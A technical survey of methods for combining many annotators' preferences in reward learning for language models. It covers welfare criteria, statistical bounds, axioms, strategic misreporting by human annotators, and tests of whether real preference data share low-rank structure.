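Another problem is that $C^*$ uses the features of the chosen responses, while comparisons only reveal differences between responses' features. If a feature depends on the prompt alone, no comparison covers it, and $C^*$ can be infinite even though the feature doesn't affect which response is best. Park and colleagues avoid this for personal policies by measuring a policy's value relative to a known reference policy. For linear rewards, their coefficient is at most $\|\bar\phi(\pi) - \bar\phi_{\text{ref}}\|_{\Sigma_*^{-1}}$, where such features cancel. If the reference policy generates one response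 of each pair in the data, and the target policy gives no response more than 100 times as often as the source of the other response does, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Subtracting a reference value is harmless for one annotator or for the average, but it changes what the minimum and the geometric mean measure.

### Annotators with little data

Because $C^*$ is a maximum over annotators, one annotator whose comparisons miss the features of $\pi^*$ determines the bound for everyone. For a given policy, adding annotators can raise this maximum but cannot lower it.

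Unequal numbers of comparisons cause a similar problem. The radius $\Gamma$ is the same for all annotators, so it has to be large enough for the annotator with the fewest comparisons. The natural remedy is to give each annotator a radius based on their own number of comparisons.

With separate radii, pessimism can make the egalitarian criterion favor people with less data, because their estimated values are penalized more. Suppose Anna has answered 2,500 questions and Ben 100, so that her penalty is 0.2 and his is 1.0. One policy has estimated values of 3.0 for Anna and 3.6 for Ben, and another has 2.9 and 4.2. Before the penalties, the first policy has the higher minimum (3.0 against 2.9). After they are subtracted, the first policy's minimum is 2.6 (Ben's) and the second's is 2.7 (Anna's), so the criterion selects the second policy, which has the higher estimated value for Ben.

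This is undesirable in extreme cases. If Ben has answered only five questions, his worst case may be the lowest under every policy. The method then maximizes only Ben's worst case, partly by choosing responses with features that his five questions happened to cover. More answers from Ben would help far more than the same number from anyone else. Under the average criterion, his penalty has a weight of only $1/M$, so the problem hardly arises.

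### Lower bounds

For Nash welfare, Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a suboptimality below order

$$C\sqrt{\frac rn}$$

over all problems whose coverage coefficient is at most $C$ (for $r > 6$, $C \ge 2$ and $n$ at least of order $rC^2$). The construction has $r/3$ prompts. On each, one response has a well-measured reward, and another is either slightly better or slightly worse. Only a fraction $2/C^2$ of the comparisons concern the uncertain response, which leaves about $6n/(rC^2)$ per prompt. That isn't enough to detect a difference of order $C\sqrt{r/n}$, so any method will choose wrongly on a substantial share of prompts in some version of the problem.

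As $M$ grows, the upper bound approaches $C^*r/\sqrt n$ (apart from the logarithm), so a gap of $\sqrt r$ remains. Park and colleagues leave the same gap open for personal policies.

An important limitation of the welfare version is that its proof goes from one annotator to $M$ by giving all of them the same reward and copying one person's $n$ answers, random errors included, to everyone. The learner then sees $n$ distinct answers instead of $Mn$. With independent answers, the average criterion can do better, because it depends only on the mean parameter $\bar\theta$, in which most of the random errors cancel. If $U$ were known and $n$ large enough, the suboptimality would be of order $C\sqrt{r/(Mn)}$.

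Independent answers don't remove the limit for egalitarian welfare, which is the minimum over annotators. One annotator may be the worst-off under every policy, and only that person's $n$ answers contain information about their $r$ weights. Utilitarian welfare is therefore easier to learn than egalitarian welfare when there are many annotators, although the published upper bounds are the same for both.

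### What Pareto efficiency means with many annotators

A policy is Pareto efficient if no other policy makes somebody better off without making anybody worse off. The policy with the highest Nash welfare has this property, since any such improvement would raise the geometric mean. Theorem 3.7 of Zhong and colleagues gives an approximate version for the learned policy. No other policy can leave everyone at least as well off and raise one person's value by a fraction $\tau$, where

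$$\tau \;\lesssim\; C^* M\,\Gamma .$$

The extra factor $M$ arises because one person's gain hardly moves the geometric mean of a large population. If someone's value rises by a factor of $1+\tau$, the geometric mean rises only by a factor of $(1+\tau)^{1/M}$. Conversely, if the learned policy's welfare is 1% below what is possible, one person among ten could still gain up to 10%. One person among a thousand could gain by a factor of up to $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, so the guarantee rules out nothing. (The linear factor $M$ in the theorem is an approximation to this power and holds only while $\tau$ is small.)

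Suppose $C^*$ and the hidden constant are both 1. With $d = 4{,}096$, $r = 8$ and $M = 1{,}000$, each annotator would need to make more than two billion comparisons before $\tau$ falls below 1. With $M = 100{,}000$, each would need to make about a trillion.

Weaker guarantees still hold in large populations. If another policy raised everyone's value by a fraction $\tau$, the geometric mean would rise by the same fraction, so a welfare loss of 1% limits such an improvement to 1%. This is close to the notion of efficiency in earlier work, which has no factor of $M$. When only some people could gain, the protection depends on the size of their group. With the same 1% loss, another policy that hurts nobody could raise the values of a tenth of the population by at most 10.5%, but those of a hundredth by up to 170%. An approximate optimum may therefore neglect a small minority, even though Nash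 welfare is often recommended because it protects people with low values.

### The welfare results in simulation

In the simulation with 24 annotators, the joint method had a smaller loss than pooling in Nash welfare. It also had a smaller loss at every sample size when Zhong and colleagues scored the same policies by the average and by the minimum. The annotators' individual losses were more equal with the joint method.

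This is encouraging because a company may not be sure which criterion it wants. But the policies in this test were all optimized for Nash welfare, so the results don't show how well the pessimistic method works when optimizing for the average or the minimum.

### Finding the policy

The simulation had 729 possible policies, few enough to check one by one. With nine responses to each of 100 prompts, there would be about $10^{95}$ policies.

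Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt. If Anna and Ben want opposite responses to a prompt, such a policy can satisfy only one of them, while a coin flip would give each their preferred response half the time. The restriction matters less when there are many similar prompts, because a deterministic policy can favor Anna on some and Ben on others.

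The proof above also holds for random policies, and allowing them makes the computation easier. Each annotator's worst-case value is a minimum of linear functions of the response probabilities, so it is concave. Since $W_p$ is concave and increasing for every $p \le 1$, the pessimistic welfare is concave too. For 100 prompts with nine responses each, maximizing it over the 900 probabilities is a routine problem.

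A language model has far too many possible responses for this, and its outputs depend on its weights in a complicated way. Zhong and colleagues suggest alternating between improving the policy and finding the least favorable rewards, but they acknowledge that such methods require a lot of computation.

### A cheaper method based on projections

In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) criticize Zhong and colleagues' approach for requiring retraining whenever the welfare criterion changes. Their own method replaces the nonlinear problem with a series of linear ones. They mostly describe rewards for different objectives, such as harmlessness and humor, but treat rewards for different annotators as a special case.

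The user sets a target level $c$, and the target set contains all value vectors $v$ with $W_p(v) \ge c$. In each round, the method averages the value vectors of the policies found so far and finds the point in the target set closest to that average. The direction from the average to that point gives the weights for the next round, in which the method finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of values. The final policy picks one of the rounds' policies at random.

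For example, suppose that only two policies are available, with values of (10, 1) and (1, 10) for Anna and Ben, and we want both to get at least 5. Neither policy meets this target alone. If the method starts with the policy that favors Anna, the closest point in the target set is (10, 5). Moving towards that point increases only Ben's value, so the next round puts all the weight on him and finds the other policy. The average is now (5.5, 5.5), which meets the target.

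The linear problems are cheap because of the penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. With this penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards has a known form. If $\pi_m$ is the best policy for annotator $m$ alone and the weights $w_m$ add up to 1, then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \prod_{m=1}^M \pi_m(a \mid s)^{w_m} .$$

Once the $M$ policies exist, changing the criterion requires no further training. A thousand annotators would require a thousand policies, but the shared low-rank structure could reduce this number. Under that structure, every weighted sum of rewards is a combination of the same $r$ scores, so one policy per score, plus the pre-trained model, would be enough.

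The statistical guarantee of Xiong and Singh is weaker. After $T$ rounds, the learned policy's distance from the target set exceeds the smallest possible distance by at most order

$$\frac{M^{3/2}\sqrt d}{\sqrt n}\,H \;+\; \frac{b\sqrt M}{\sqrt T}$$

up to logarithms, where $b$ is the largest possible reward. The factor $H$ grows with the inverse of $\lambda_{\min} + 1/n$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of any annotator's covariance matrix. The data must therefore cover every direction, and not only the features of the best policy. If $n < d$, then $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ and the bound grows with $n$ instead of shrinking. It also doesn't use any structure that annotators share.

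An error in the target level $c$ also weakens the guarantee. For the egalitarian criterion, Xiong and Singh prove that if $c$ differs from the best achievable minimum by $\epsilon$, the policy closest to the target set has a minimum within $(\sqrt M + 1)\epsilon$ of the best. With a thousand annotators, an error of 0.1 in $c$ could therefore leave the minimum up to 3.3 below the best.

They tested a simplified version on Llama 2 7B with seven rounds, using existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. With $p = 0.5$ and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the simplified version came within 0.015 of the target set. Combining the policies with fixed weights gave a distance of 0.103, and training directly on the aggregated reward gave 1.314. For harmlessness and humor, the distances were 0.720 with the simplified version and 0.723 with fixed weights, so the extra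 rounds made almost no difference.

Xiong and Singh also report better results than MaxMin-RLHF. Their figures support this for harmlessness and helpfulness, where the lower of the two rewards was 0.034 with their method and −0.135 with MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humor, MaxMin-RLHF did better on the same measure, with 1.146 against 1.097. The reward models were given, so these experiments test only the optimization, not how errors in rewards learned from people affect the policy.

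## Whether learned rewards can be compared across people

The welfare theorems guarantee nearly the highest welfare under the annotators' true rewards. This guarantee is meaningful for people's welfare only if a reward of zero means the same for Anna as for Ben, a gap of 1 matters as much to her as to him, and both answer truthfully, none of which can be established from comparisons alone.

### The zero

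The constant $C_0 > BL$ that Zhong and colleagues add to everyone's rewards is a convention. They acknowledge that a different constant may change the best policy, so their guarantees hold only for the constant they chose.

For example, let $BL = 1$. Before the constant is added, policy A gives Anna 1 and Ben −0.6, and policy B gives both of them 0.

| $C_0$ | Anna and Ben under A | Geometric mean, A against B | Average, A against B |
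|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.2 and 0.6 | 1.15 against **1.20** | **1.4** against 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 and 2.4 | **3.10** against 3.00 | **3.2** against 3.0 |

The Nash choice switches from B to A at $C_0 = 1.5$, while the average favors A for every constant. If $\bar v$ and $\operatorname{Var}(v)$ are the mean and variance of the annotators' values before the constant is added, then for large $C_0$

$$\text{geometric mean} \;\approx\; C_0 + \bar v - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(v)}{2C_0}.$$

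Nash welfare is roughly the average minus a penalty for inequality, and the penalty shrinks as $C_0$ grows. A larger $C_0$ also tightens the error bound for Nash welfare, so choosing $C_0$ for a tighter bound moves the criterion towards the average.

Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't affect the egalitarian choice, but adding different constants can. In the example, the minimum is −0.6 under A and 0 under B, so the egalitarian choice is B. If we add 1 to Ben's rewards only, which doesn't change how he answers any question, A gives (1, 0.4) and B gives (0, 1), so the choice becomes A.

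We can avoid choosing constants by measuring each person's gain relative to a reference policy, such as the pre-trained model, and maximizing the product of the gains. Zhong and colleagues mention this method, called the Nash bargaining solution. The constants cancel, but the result depends on the reference. If the pre-trained model gives Anna a reward of −0.5 and Ben −0.8, the products are 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, so B is chosen. If it gives Anna −0.2 instead, the products are 0.24 and 0.16, and the choice changes to A, which Anna prefers. A starting model that already suits Anna can therefore lead to a better outcome for her. With many annotators, there may also be no policy that improves on the reference for everyone.

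Park and colleagues describe a variant that uses each person's lowest reward as the zero, so the choice depends on responses that nobody would pick. Suppose the lowest rewards are −0.5 for Anna and −0.8 for Ben, and B wins. Adding a response that Ben rates at −1 and Anna at −0.5 changes the products to 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the rule now selects A, which is worse for Ben.

### The unit

A Bradley–Terry fit estimates reward divided by temperature, so a large fitted reward can reflect either strong preferences or consistent answers. Suppose Anna gains 1 if the policy gives response A instead of B, and Ben loses 1. Anna answers with a temperature of 0.5 and chooses A 88% of the time. Ben answers with a temperature of 2 and chooses B 62% of the time. Their fitted reward gaps between A and B are +2 and −0.5. Although the two care equally, the average gap is 0.75 in favor of A, and four people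 like Ben would be needed to offset Anna.

Asking the same questions again doesn't separate reward from temperature, because how often someone repeats an answer also depends on the ratio between them. Separating them requires a different kind of information, such as what people would give up to get their preferred response.

The problem also affects groups that are treated as one annotator. If 80% of a group have a gap of +5 and 20% have a gap of −5, the mean gap is 3, but the group's pooled gap is 1.36. A group whose members all have a gap of 3 would count more than twice as much as this one in the average over groups.

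One could rescale every annotator's rewards so that their gaps have a root-mean-square size of 1. This removes differences in temperature, but it also removes real differences in how much people care, and it amplifies noise. With $r = 10$ known shared directions, someone who answers 100 questions by flipping a coin gets fitted gaps of typically about 0.63 from noise alone. Rescaling would give that noise the same weight as another person's strong preferences.

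Multiplying one person's values by a constant multiplies the Nash welfare of every policy by the same factor, which Zhong and colleagues count as an advantage. Nash welfare still depends on temperature, however, because a change of temperature rescales only $\theta_m$ and leaves $C_0$ unchanged. In the first example with $C_0 = 1.2$, Nash welfare favored B. If Ben answers less consistently, so that his fitted reward for A is −0.3 instead of −0.6, the geometric mean for A rises to 1.41 and Nash welfare favors A. Measuring gains from a reference policy also solves this problem, because the temperature then multiplies the whole gain.

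The theory of Park and colleagues makes the opposite choice about which changes should be harmless. They combine rewards by

$$\frac1\alpha\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M e^{\alpha R_m}\Big),$$

which approaches the average as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and the minimum as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$. Adding a common constant to all rewards doesn't change which response is best under this rule, but doubling them all can. The isoelastic family of Zhong and colleagues has the reverse property.

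| Criterion | Same constant added for everyone | Separate constants | Same factor for everyone | Separate factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Minimum | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Geometric mean | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | No effect | No effect |
| Exponential rule of Park and colleagues, finite $\alpha \ne 0$ | No effect | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
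| Product of gains over a fixed reference policy | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Park and colleagues note that this led researchers to work with numerical utilities instead, citing Amartya Sen and Hervé Moulin. But in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen proved that the impossibility remains with numerical utilities if neither their zeros nor their units are comparable across people. The product of gains avoids this impossibility only by violating one of Arrow's conditions, since its ranking of two policies depends on a third, the reference policy.

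Zhong and colleagues report that, within the isoelastic family, only the average is unaffected by adding a different constant to each annotator's reward, and only the geometric mean is unaffected by multiplying each reward by a different factor. Bradley–Terry data determine neither the constant nor the factor for any annotator, so no member of the family is unaffected by both.

### A lottery that no other lottery beats

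Zhong and colleagues also give a method that needs no rewards at all. For each annotator and prompt, define the margin of response $a$ over response $b$ as

$$N_m(a,b) = 2P_m(a \succ b) - 1,$$

which is 1 if the annotator always prefers $a$ and −1 if they always prefer $b$. Let $\bar N$ be the average over annotators. A *von Neumann winner* is a lottery $p$ over responses such that

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,\bar N(a,b) \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every other lottery } q.$$

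A von Neumann winner is a lottery over responses that wins at least half of the comparisons against any alternative, on average over annotators, as does the policy that Nash learning aims for. Such a lottery always exists, even when preferences form a cycle. If three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No reward function can represent this cycle, but choosing each response with probability 1/3 is a von Neumann winner.

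The von Neumann winner depends only on choice probabilities, so it doesn't require a zero point for rewards. No one's margin can exceed 1, however large their fitted reward. But people who choose more consistently still have more influence. In the example with Anna and Ben, the margins are +0.76 and −0.24, so A still wins. Zhong and colleagues show that with one or two annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model, this winner always agrees with the average of the rewards. With three or more, the two can disagree, as the pooled reward and the average did in the earlier example with gaps of +5 and −1.5.

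To learn the winner from data, the method estimates every margin, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, and solves the resulting two-player game by linear programming. With $S$ prompts and $J$ responses to each, Theorem 4.1 guarantees that no lottery beats the learned one by a margin of more than

$$\epsilon = 8J\log\Big(\frac{4MSJ^2}{\delta}\Big)\sqrt{\frac Cn},$$

where $C$ measures how well the data cover pairs that include the winner's responses. If everyone judges all pairs equally often, all prompts are equally common, and the winner is a single response, then $C = SJ(J-1)/2$. The bound on $\epsilon$ therefore grows roughly like $J^2$, and the number of comparisons needed like $J^4$.

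With 24 annotators, three prompts, nine responses and $\delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing $\epsilon = 0.1$ takes about 9.5 billion comparisons from each annotator. The number is this large mostly because of how the bound is proved. If every average margin is accurate to within $b$, no lottery can beat the learned one by more than $2b$, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, then gives about 1.1 million comparisons per annotator. Accounting for how errors cancel across the 24 annotators lowers this to about 47,000.

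However, the method estimates a separate number for each pair of responses, so unlike a linear reward, it doesn't extend to responses that nobody has judged.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on one prompt with three responses and two annotators, one of whom gave twice as many answers as the other. As the data grew, the learned lottery approached the true winner. A version that pooled all answers did not, because it gave the more active annotator twice the weight.

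They also claim that the learned lottery rarely gives a response that everyone considers no better than some other response. This can't be right as stated, because if everyone is indifferent between the only two responses, each is no better than the other, and they can't both be rare. But if everyone prefers $a$ to $b$ by at least $\eta$, and prefers $a$ at least as strongly as $b$ over every other response, then the learned lottery gives $b$ with probability at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/\eta}$. Otherwise, moving that probability from $b$ to $a$ would create a lottery that beats the learned one by more than $\epsilon$.

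### Axioms for one linear reward

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, keep the linear reward but use only people's rankings. Each annotator ranks a set of responses according to some linear reward, and a rule turns these rankings into one collective ranking, which must also come from a linear reward. They test rules against two axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone ranks $a$ above $b$, so does the collective ranking.
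- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns its ranking.

Fitting one linear Bradley–Terry reward to everybody's rankings violates both axioms. The proof uses three responses with features $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$, and a near-copy of each. With specific numbers, the copies are $a' = (1.99, 1)$, $b' = (0.99, 1)$ and $c' = (-0.01, 0.005)$. Let two thirds of annotators have $\theta = (1,3)$ and one third $\theta = (-1,0)$. The majority ranks the responses $a, a', b, b', c', c$ and the minority ranks them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. (The paper gives the majority's parameter as $(1,1)$, which would put $c'$ below $c$. A larger second weight repairs the example.)

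Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, but the fitted parameter is about $(0.47, 0)$, which gives $c'$ a slightly lower reward than $c$. The first feature alone explains the majorities among $a$, $b$ and $c$ as well as any linear reward can, so the fit gives the second feature hardly any weight. The unanimous preference for $c'$ has little influence because the two responses have almost the same features, and ranking $c'$ above $c$ would require a large change in $\theta$.

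According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since found such violations as well. Pareto optimality fails because of the combination of pooling and linearity. If each response has its own free score, the pooled fit ranks responses by Borda count, which satisfies the axiom. Averaging separate linear rewards also satisfies it, since a difference that is positive for everyone has a positive average. In the example, the average parameter is $(0.33, 2)$, which correctly puts $c'$ above $c$. Pareto optimality holds for any positive weights on the annotators, so incomparable units can't cause a violation when we average separate rewards, though they do affect whose interests prevail when people disagree.

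Ge and colleagues also consider rules that use only the majority's preference in each pair of responses. Some of these satisfy majority consistency, but all of them violate Pareto optimality when the collective reward has to be linear. The rule that Ge and colleagues propose satisfies both axioms. It counts how many responses each response beats by majority, then fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the most wins among those that some linear reward could rank there without contradicting a unanimous preference. Linear programs can quickly check whether such a reward exists.

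If the rankings are known, differences in annotators' consistency don't affect the rule's result. But the rule ignores how strongly people feel, so two people with mild preferences outweigh one person with a strong opposing preference.

In practice, no one ranks every response. Ge and colleagues suggest fitting a parameter to each person's comparisons and deriving the ranking from it, which reintroduces estimation errors. Unanimity is especially sensitive to these errors. If each of 1,000 estimated rewards has a 1% chance of ordering a given pair wrongly, independently of the others, a truly unanimous preference will look unanimous with a probability of about 0.004%, so the protection for unanimous preferences would hardly ever apply.

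Another axiom requires that adding near-copies of a response not change the outcome. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that satisfies a version of this axiom by reweighting the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss.

### Annotators who answer strategically

If consistent answers increase an annotator's influence, people can gain influence without misstating which response they prefer. Ben, with a fitted gap of 0.5, could choose response B every time instead of 62% of the time, perhaps without thinking of it as lying. His estimated gap would rise as far as the cap $B$ on the parameters allows.

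Park and colleagues give an example in which one annotator gains by misreporting. Annotators state the probability with which they favor each of two answers. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives to each answer, and rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. One dissenter favors the first answer with probability 0.6, and all other annotators favor it with probability 0.2. Honest reports give minimums of 0.2 and 0.4, so the first answer gets 1/3. If the dissenter claims 13/15 instead, the minimums are 0.2 and 2/15, and the first answer gets the 0.6 that the dissenter wanted, no matter how many other annotators there are.

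Annotators can also manipulate the average. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by answering according to a false reward. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic welfare method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof, even with unlimited data. Suppose Anna has $\theta = (1,0)$ and Ben has $\theta = (0,1)$, and two responses have features $a = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b = (\tfrac34, 0)$. If both answer honestly, $a$ has a total reward of 1 and $b$ has 0.75, so averaging picks $a$. If Anna answers as though her parameter were $(1,-1)$, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, so averaging picks $b$. Her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

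Anna does this by pretending to dislike a feature that she doesn't care about. Limiting parameters to length 1 wouldn't stop her, because $(0.71, -0.71)$ also makes $b$ win, by 0.53 to 0.5. Pessimism doesn't help either, since it guards against random errors, and more data only makes the estimate of her false reward more precise. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can reduce average welfare from nearly the highest possible value to nearly zero.

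A fully strategyproof method can give a much lower average reward than the best possible. By a classical theorem on voting, such a method must in essence either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. Suppose it follows Anna, whose favorite response has reward 1 for her and 0 for everyone else, while another response has reward 0.99 for everyone. With $M$ annotators, the average reward is then $1/M$ instead of 0.99. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that, for rewards between 0 and 1, every strategyproof method can fall short of the best average by $(M-1)/M$. With a thousand annotators, the worst-case guarantee is 0.1% of the best possible average.

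#### Paying for influence

Payments can get around this result. In the mechanism of Park and colleagues, annotators again report probabilities $P_m$, and the collective opinion $\bar P$ is the one with the smallest total distance from all reports. Annotator $m$ then pays

$$\sum_{j\ne m} d(P_j, \bar P) \;-\; \min_p \sum_{j \ne m} d(P_j, p),$$

which is the amount by which their report moves the outcome away from what the others want. (The formula as printed has the annotator's own opinion in both sums, which is evidently a slip.) An annotator's loss is their distance from the outcome plus this payment. Up to a term they can't influence, that is the total distance for everybody if the others are honest. The rule already minimizes this total when the annotator reports honestly, so there is nothing to gain from lying.

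Suppose two annotators favor the first answer with probability 0.2 and a third favors it with probability 0.6. If $d$ is the KL divergence of the outcome from a person's opinion, the rule takes the geometric mean of the reports and rescales it. The first answer then gets probability 0.31. The third annotator loses 0.17 from the distance between the outcome and their opinion, and pays 0.07. They could move the outcome to 0.6 by reporting 0.98, but would then pay 0.76.

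The result assumes that one unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If the third annotator minds the distance ten times as much, honesty gives a loss of $1.69 + 0.07 = 1.76$, and the false report is worth paying 0.76 for. The payments therefore still require comparing units across people, now in money, and richer people may find it easier to buy influence. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose such payments as a tax, or an AI company could build them into what it pays its labelers.

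#### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method without payments. It estimates each annotator's $\theta_m$ separately and takes the median of each coordinate, with pessimism about the estimation errors. If five people's weights on a feature are −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 3, the median is 0.5. If the person with 0.8 claims 10 instead, the median stays at 0.5, but the mean rises from 0.7 to 2.54.

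The guarantee requires that a policy can set the average level of every feature independently within some range. With exact estimates, the best policy then pushes each feature to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of the median weight. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so the scale of anyone's rewards doesn't matter, and lying about a feature can only move it in the wrong direction. With finite data, annotator $m$ can gain at most order

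$$\kappa_m\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

from lying. Here $\kappa_m$ is the largest coverage coefficient over all policies, and not just for the best one, because a false report could lead the method to any policy.

If everyone is honest, the loss in average welfare is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(M/\delta)}{M}} \;+\; M\,C^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(M/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The first term is the distance between the median and the mean. It shrinks with more annotators only if the two agree in the population, for example when tastes are symmetric around the average. If a third of people have a weight of 5 and the rest −1.5, the median stays at −1.5 and the mean at 0.67, so the method keeps making the opposite choice to the one based on the mean. The second term grows with $M$. With $d = 10$, $M = 100$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $C^* = 1$, it falls to 0.1 only after about 18 million comparisons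 per annotator, even ignoring the hidden constant. The factor $M$ may be avoidable, since a median never moves further than the largest individual error in that coordinate.

The assumption that features are independent is harder to satisfy. Adding a safety warning makes a response longer, so a policy can't set length and warnings separately, and a majority vote on each could produce a combination that no response has.

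## Whether real human preference data has a shared low-rank structure

Sharing directions across annotators reduces the number of comparisons needed only if real people's rewards have the structure that the bounds assume. The bounds assume that people disagree, that their disagreements last, and that a few shared directions describe those disagreements. Each claim needs its own test, because evidence that people disagree is not evidence for the other two claims.

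### Three claims and their tests

Two people with identical rewards will often give different answers. If both choose response A with probability 60%, they disagree 48% of the time. So the useful comparison is with how often people contradict themselves. Let $p_m$ be annotator $m$'s probability of choosing A. Someone who judges the pair twice, with independent errors, gives the same answer with probability $p_m^2 + (1-p_m)^2$. Averaged over annotators, this exceeds the probability that two randomly chosen annotators agree by exactly

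$$2\operatorname{Var}(p_m).$$

Lasting disagreement therefore exists if people agree with themselves more often than with each other. This test requires no features and no reward model.

The second claim is about prediction. To test it, we can fit a reward to each annotator and compare how well a person's own reward and someone else's predict that person's held-out choices. If their own reward predicts no better, we have found nothing specific to that person. A similar test removes the personal part of a fitted model and measures how much accuracy falls.

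We can test the third claim by comparing held-out accuracy across ranks. If a few directions are enough, the accuracy of personal rewards should rise with $r$ and soon level off. Accuracy that is flat from $r = 1$ onwards is ambiguous, because there may be nothing personal to learn at any rank. Removing the personal part also helps resolve this ambiguity.

Any of these tests can fail because the method is weak, so researchers use planted controls, in which they add a known personal signal to the data and check whether the method finds it.

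Accuracy is not very sensitive to differences between annotators. Suppose everyone shares a reward whose gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew that reward exactly could predict only 67.5% of answers, because answers are partly random. If annotators' gaps also vary around the shared ones with a variance of 0.1, knowing each annotator's reward exactly adds only about 0.9 percentage points. With a variance of 0.5, it adds about 4 points.

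### How much each person contributes

PRISM is a dataset of 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. It is useful for this question because it covers contested topics and records who made each judgment. But each participant had only a handful of conversations. Bose and colleagues kept participants with at least six conversations and used half of each person's conversations for fitting, which left about four comparisons per person. Eldagla and colleagues split the data differently and had about 15 comparisons per person.

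Community Alignment covers 15,000 people. Eldagla and colleagues took the English-language data and sampled 200 people with at least 50 comparisons each. The median person in the sample had 225 comparisons, of which about 135 were used for training.

Two other human datasets have fewer annotators. In the Reddit summaries dataset mentioned earlier, Bose and colleagues found 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 38 users with at least 25 training comparisons in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

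The earlier threshold for adding another shared direction was a contribution of $\frac{1}{\kappa n}(1 + \frac dM)$ to the mean squared reward gap. It gives a rough idea of what such data can reveal. The table applies this threshold with $\kappa = 1/4$, first for all 4,096 features and then for an effective dimension of 400. The figure of 400 is arbitrary, but it allows for features that hardly vary in most directions.

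| Data | Annotators used in the fit | Training comparisons each | Smallest useful direction, $d = 4{,}096$ | Smallest useful direction, $d = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, split by Bose and colleagues | 643 | 4 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| PRISM, split by Eldagla and colleagues | 1,029 | 15 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Community Alignment | 200 | 135 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Reddit summaries | 20 | 100 | 8.2 | 0.84 |
| Chatbot Arena | 19 | 25 | 35 | 3.5 |

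For comparison, a shared reward that predicts 67.5% of answers has a mean squared gap of about 1. If all 4,096 features count, a personal direction on Community Alignment would need a gap nearly two thirds that size to be worth including, and on most of the other datasets it would need a gap larger than the shared reward's. The formula is a large-sample approximation and ignores penalties on large parameters, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

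None of these datasets comes close to meeting the condition $n > d$ in the theorem on joint estimation, let alone to having the 48,000 comparisons per person that the theorem requires even with a loose tolerance.

### Simulated users have the structure by construction

PersonalLLM simulates its users. Ten reward models scored the answers to 10,402 prompts, and each user's reward is a weighted average of the ten scores, with randomly drawn weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. The users' rewards are therefore combinations of at most ten shared directions, and LoRe places the same restrictions on its weights.

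The users are also unusually easy to learn from. For each prompt, Bose and colleagues kept only the responses that the user scored highest and lowest, so the comparisons contain no near-ties or random errors. In the most diverse population, nearly every user follows one of ten reward models, so the users effectively form ten clusters.

Bose and colleagues fitted LoRe to 1,000 such users with 45 comparisons each and adapted it to 1,000 new ones with nine each. In the most diverse population, it predicted 94.3% of existing users' choices and 93.3% of new users', compared with 86.3% and 86.4% for a pooled reward. In the least diverse one, the figures were 96.0% and 96.1%, compared with 93.2% and 93.1%. (They call this last population "near uniform". In fact, its average sum of squared weights is 0.55, as if each user followed about two reward models.)

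Even here, the advantage depends on how one trains the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* repeated the comparison with a small language model, training its features along with the rewards. In the most diverse population, LoRe did slightly worse than the pooled reward, with 89.4% against 90.3% for existing users and 88.6% against 90.5% for new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues' method reached 94.4% for existing users but only 81.1% for new ones. The paper's own method, described below, reached 95.6% and 95.1%.

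HelpSteer2 is closer to human data, because people rated each response on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. But the users are again simulated, this time as random weightings of those attributes, so their preferences span at most five directions. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, LoRe predicted 69.6% of existing users' choices, and a pooled reward predicted 63.0%. The pretrained reward model that supplied the features reached 67.0% without further training, so most of LoRe's lead over pooling came from the pooled fit making the pretrained model worse.

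In the experiments by Barreto and colleagues with users who like or dislike 13 text properties, preferences vary along at most 13 directions for the same reason. They also used existing reward models as users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. On each dataset, they trained on all but one model and adapted to the one left out using 50 comparisons. Personal rewards matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases.

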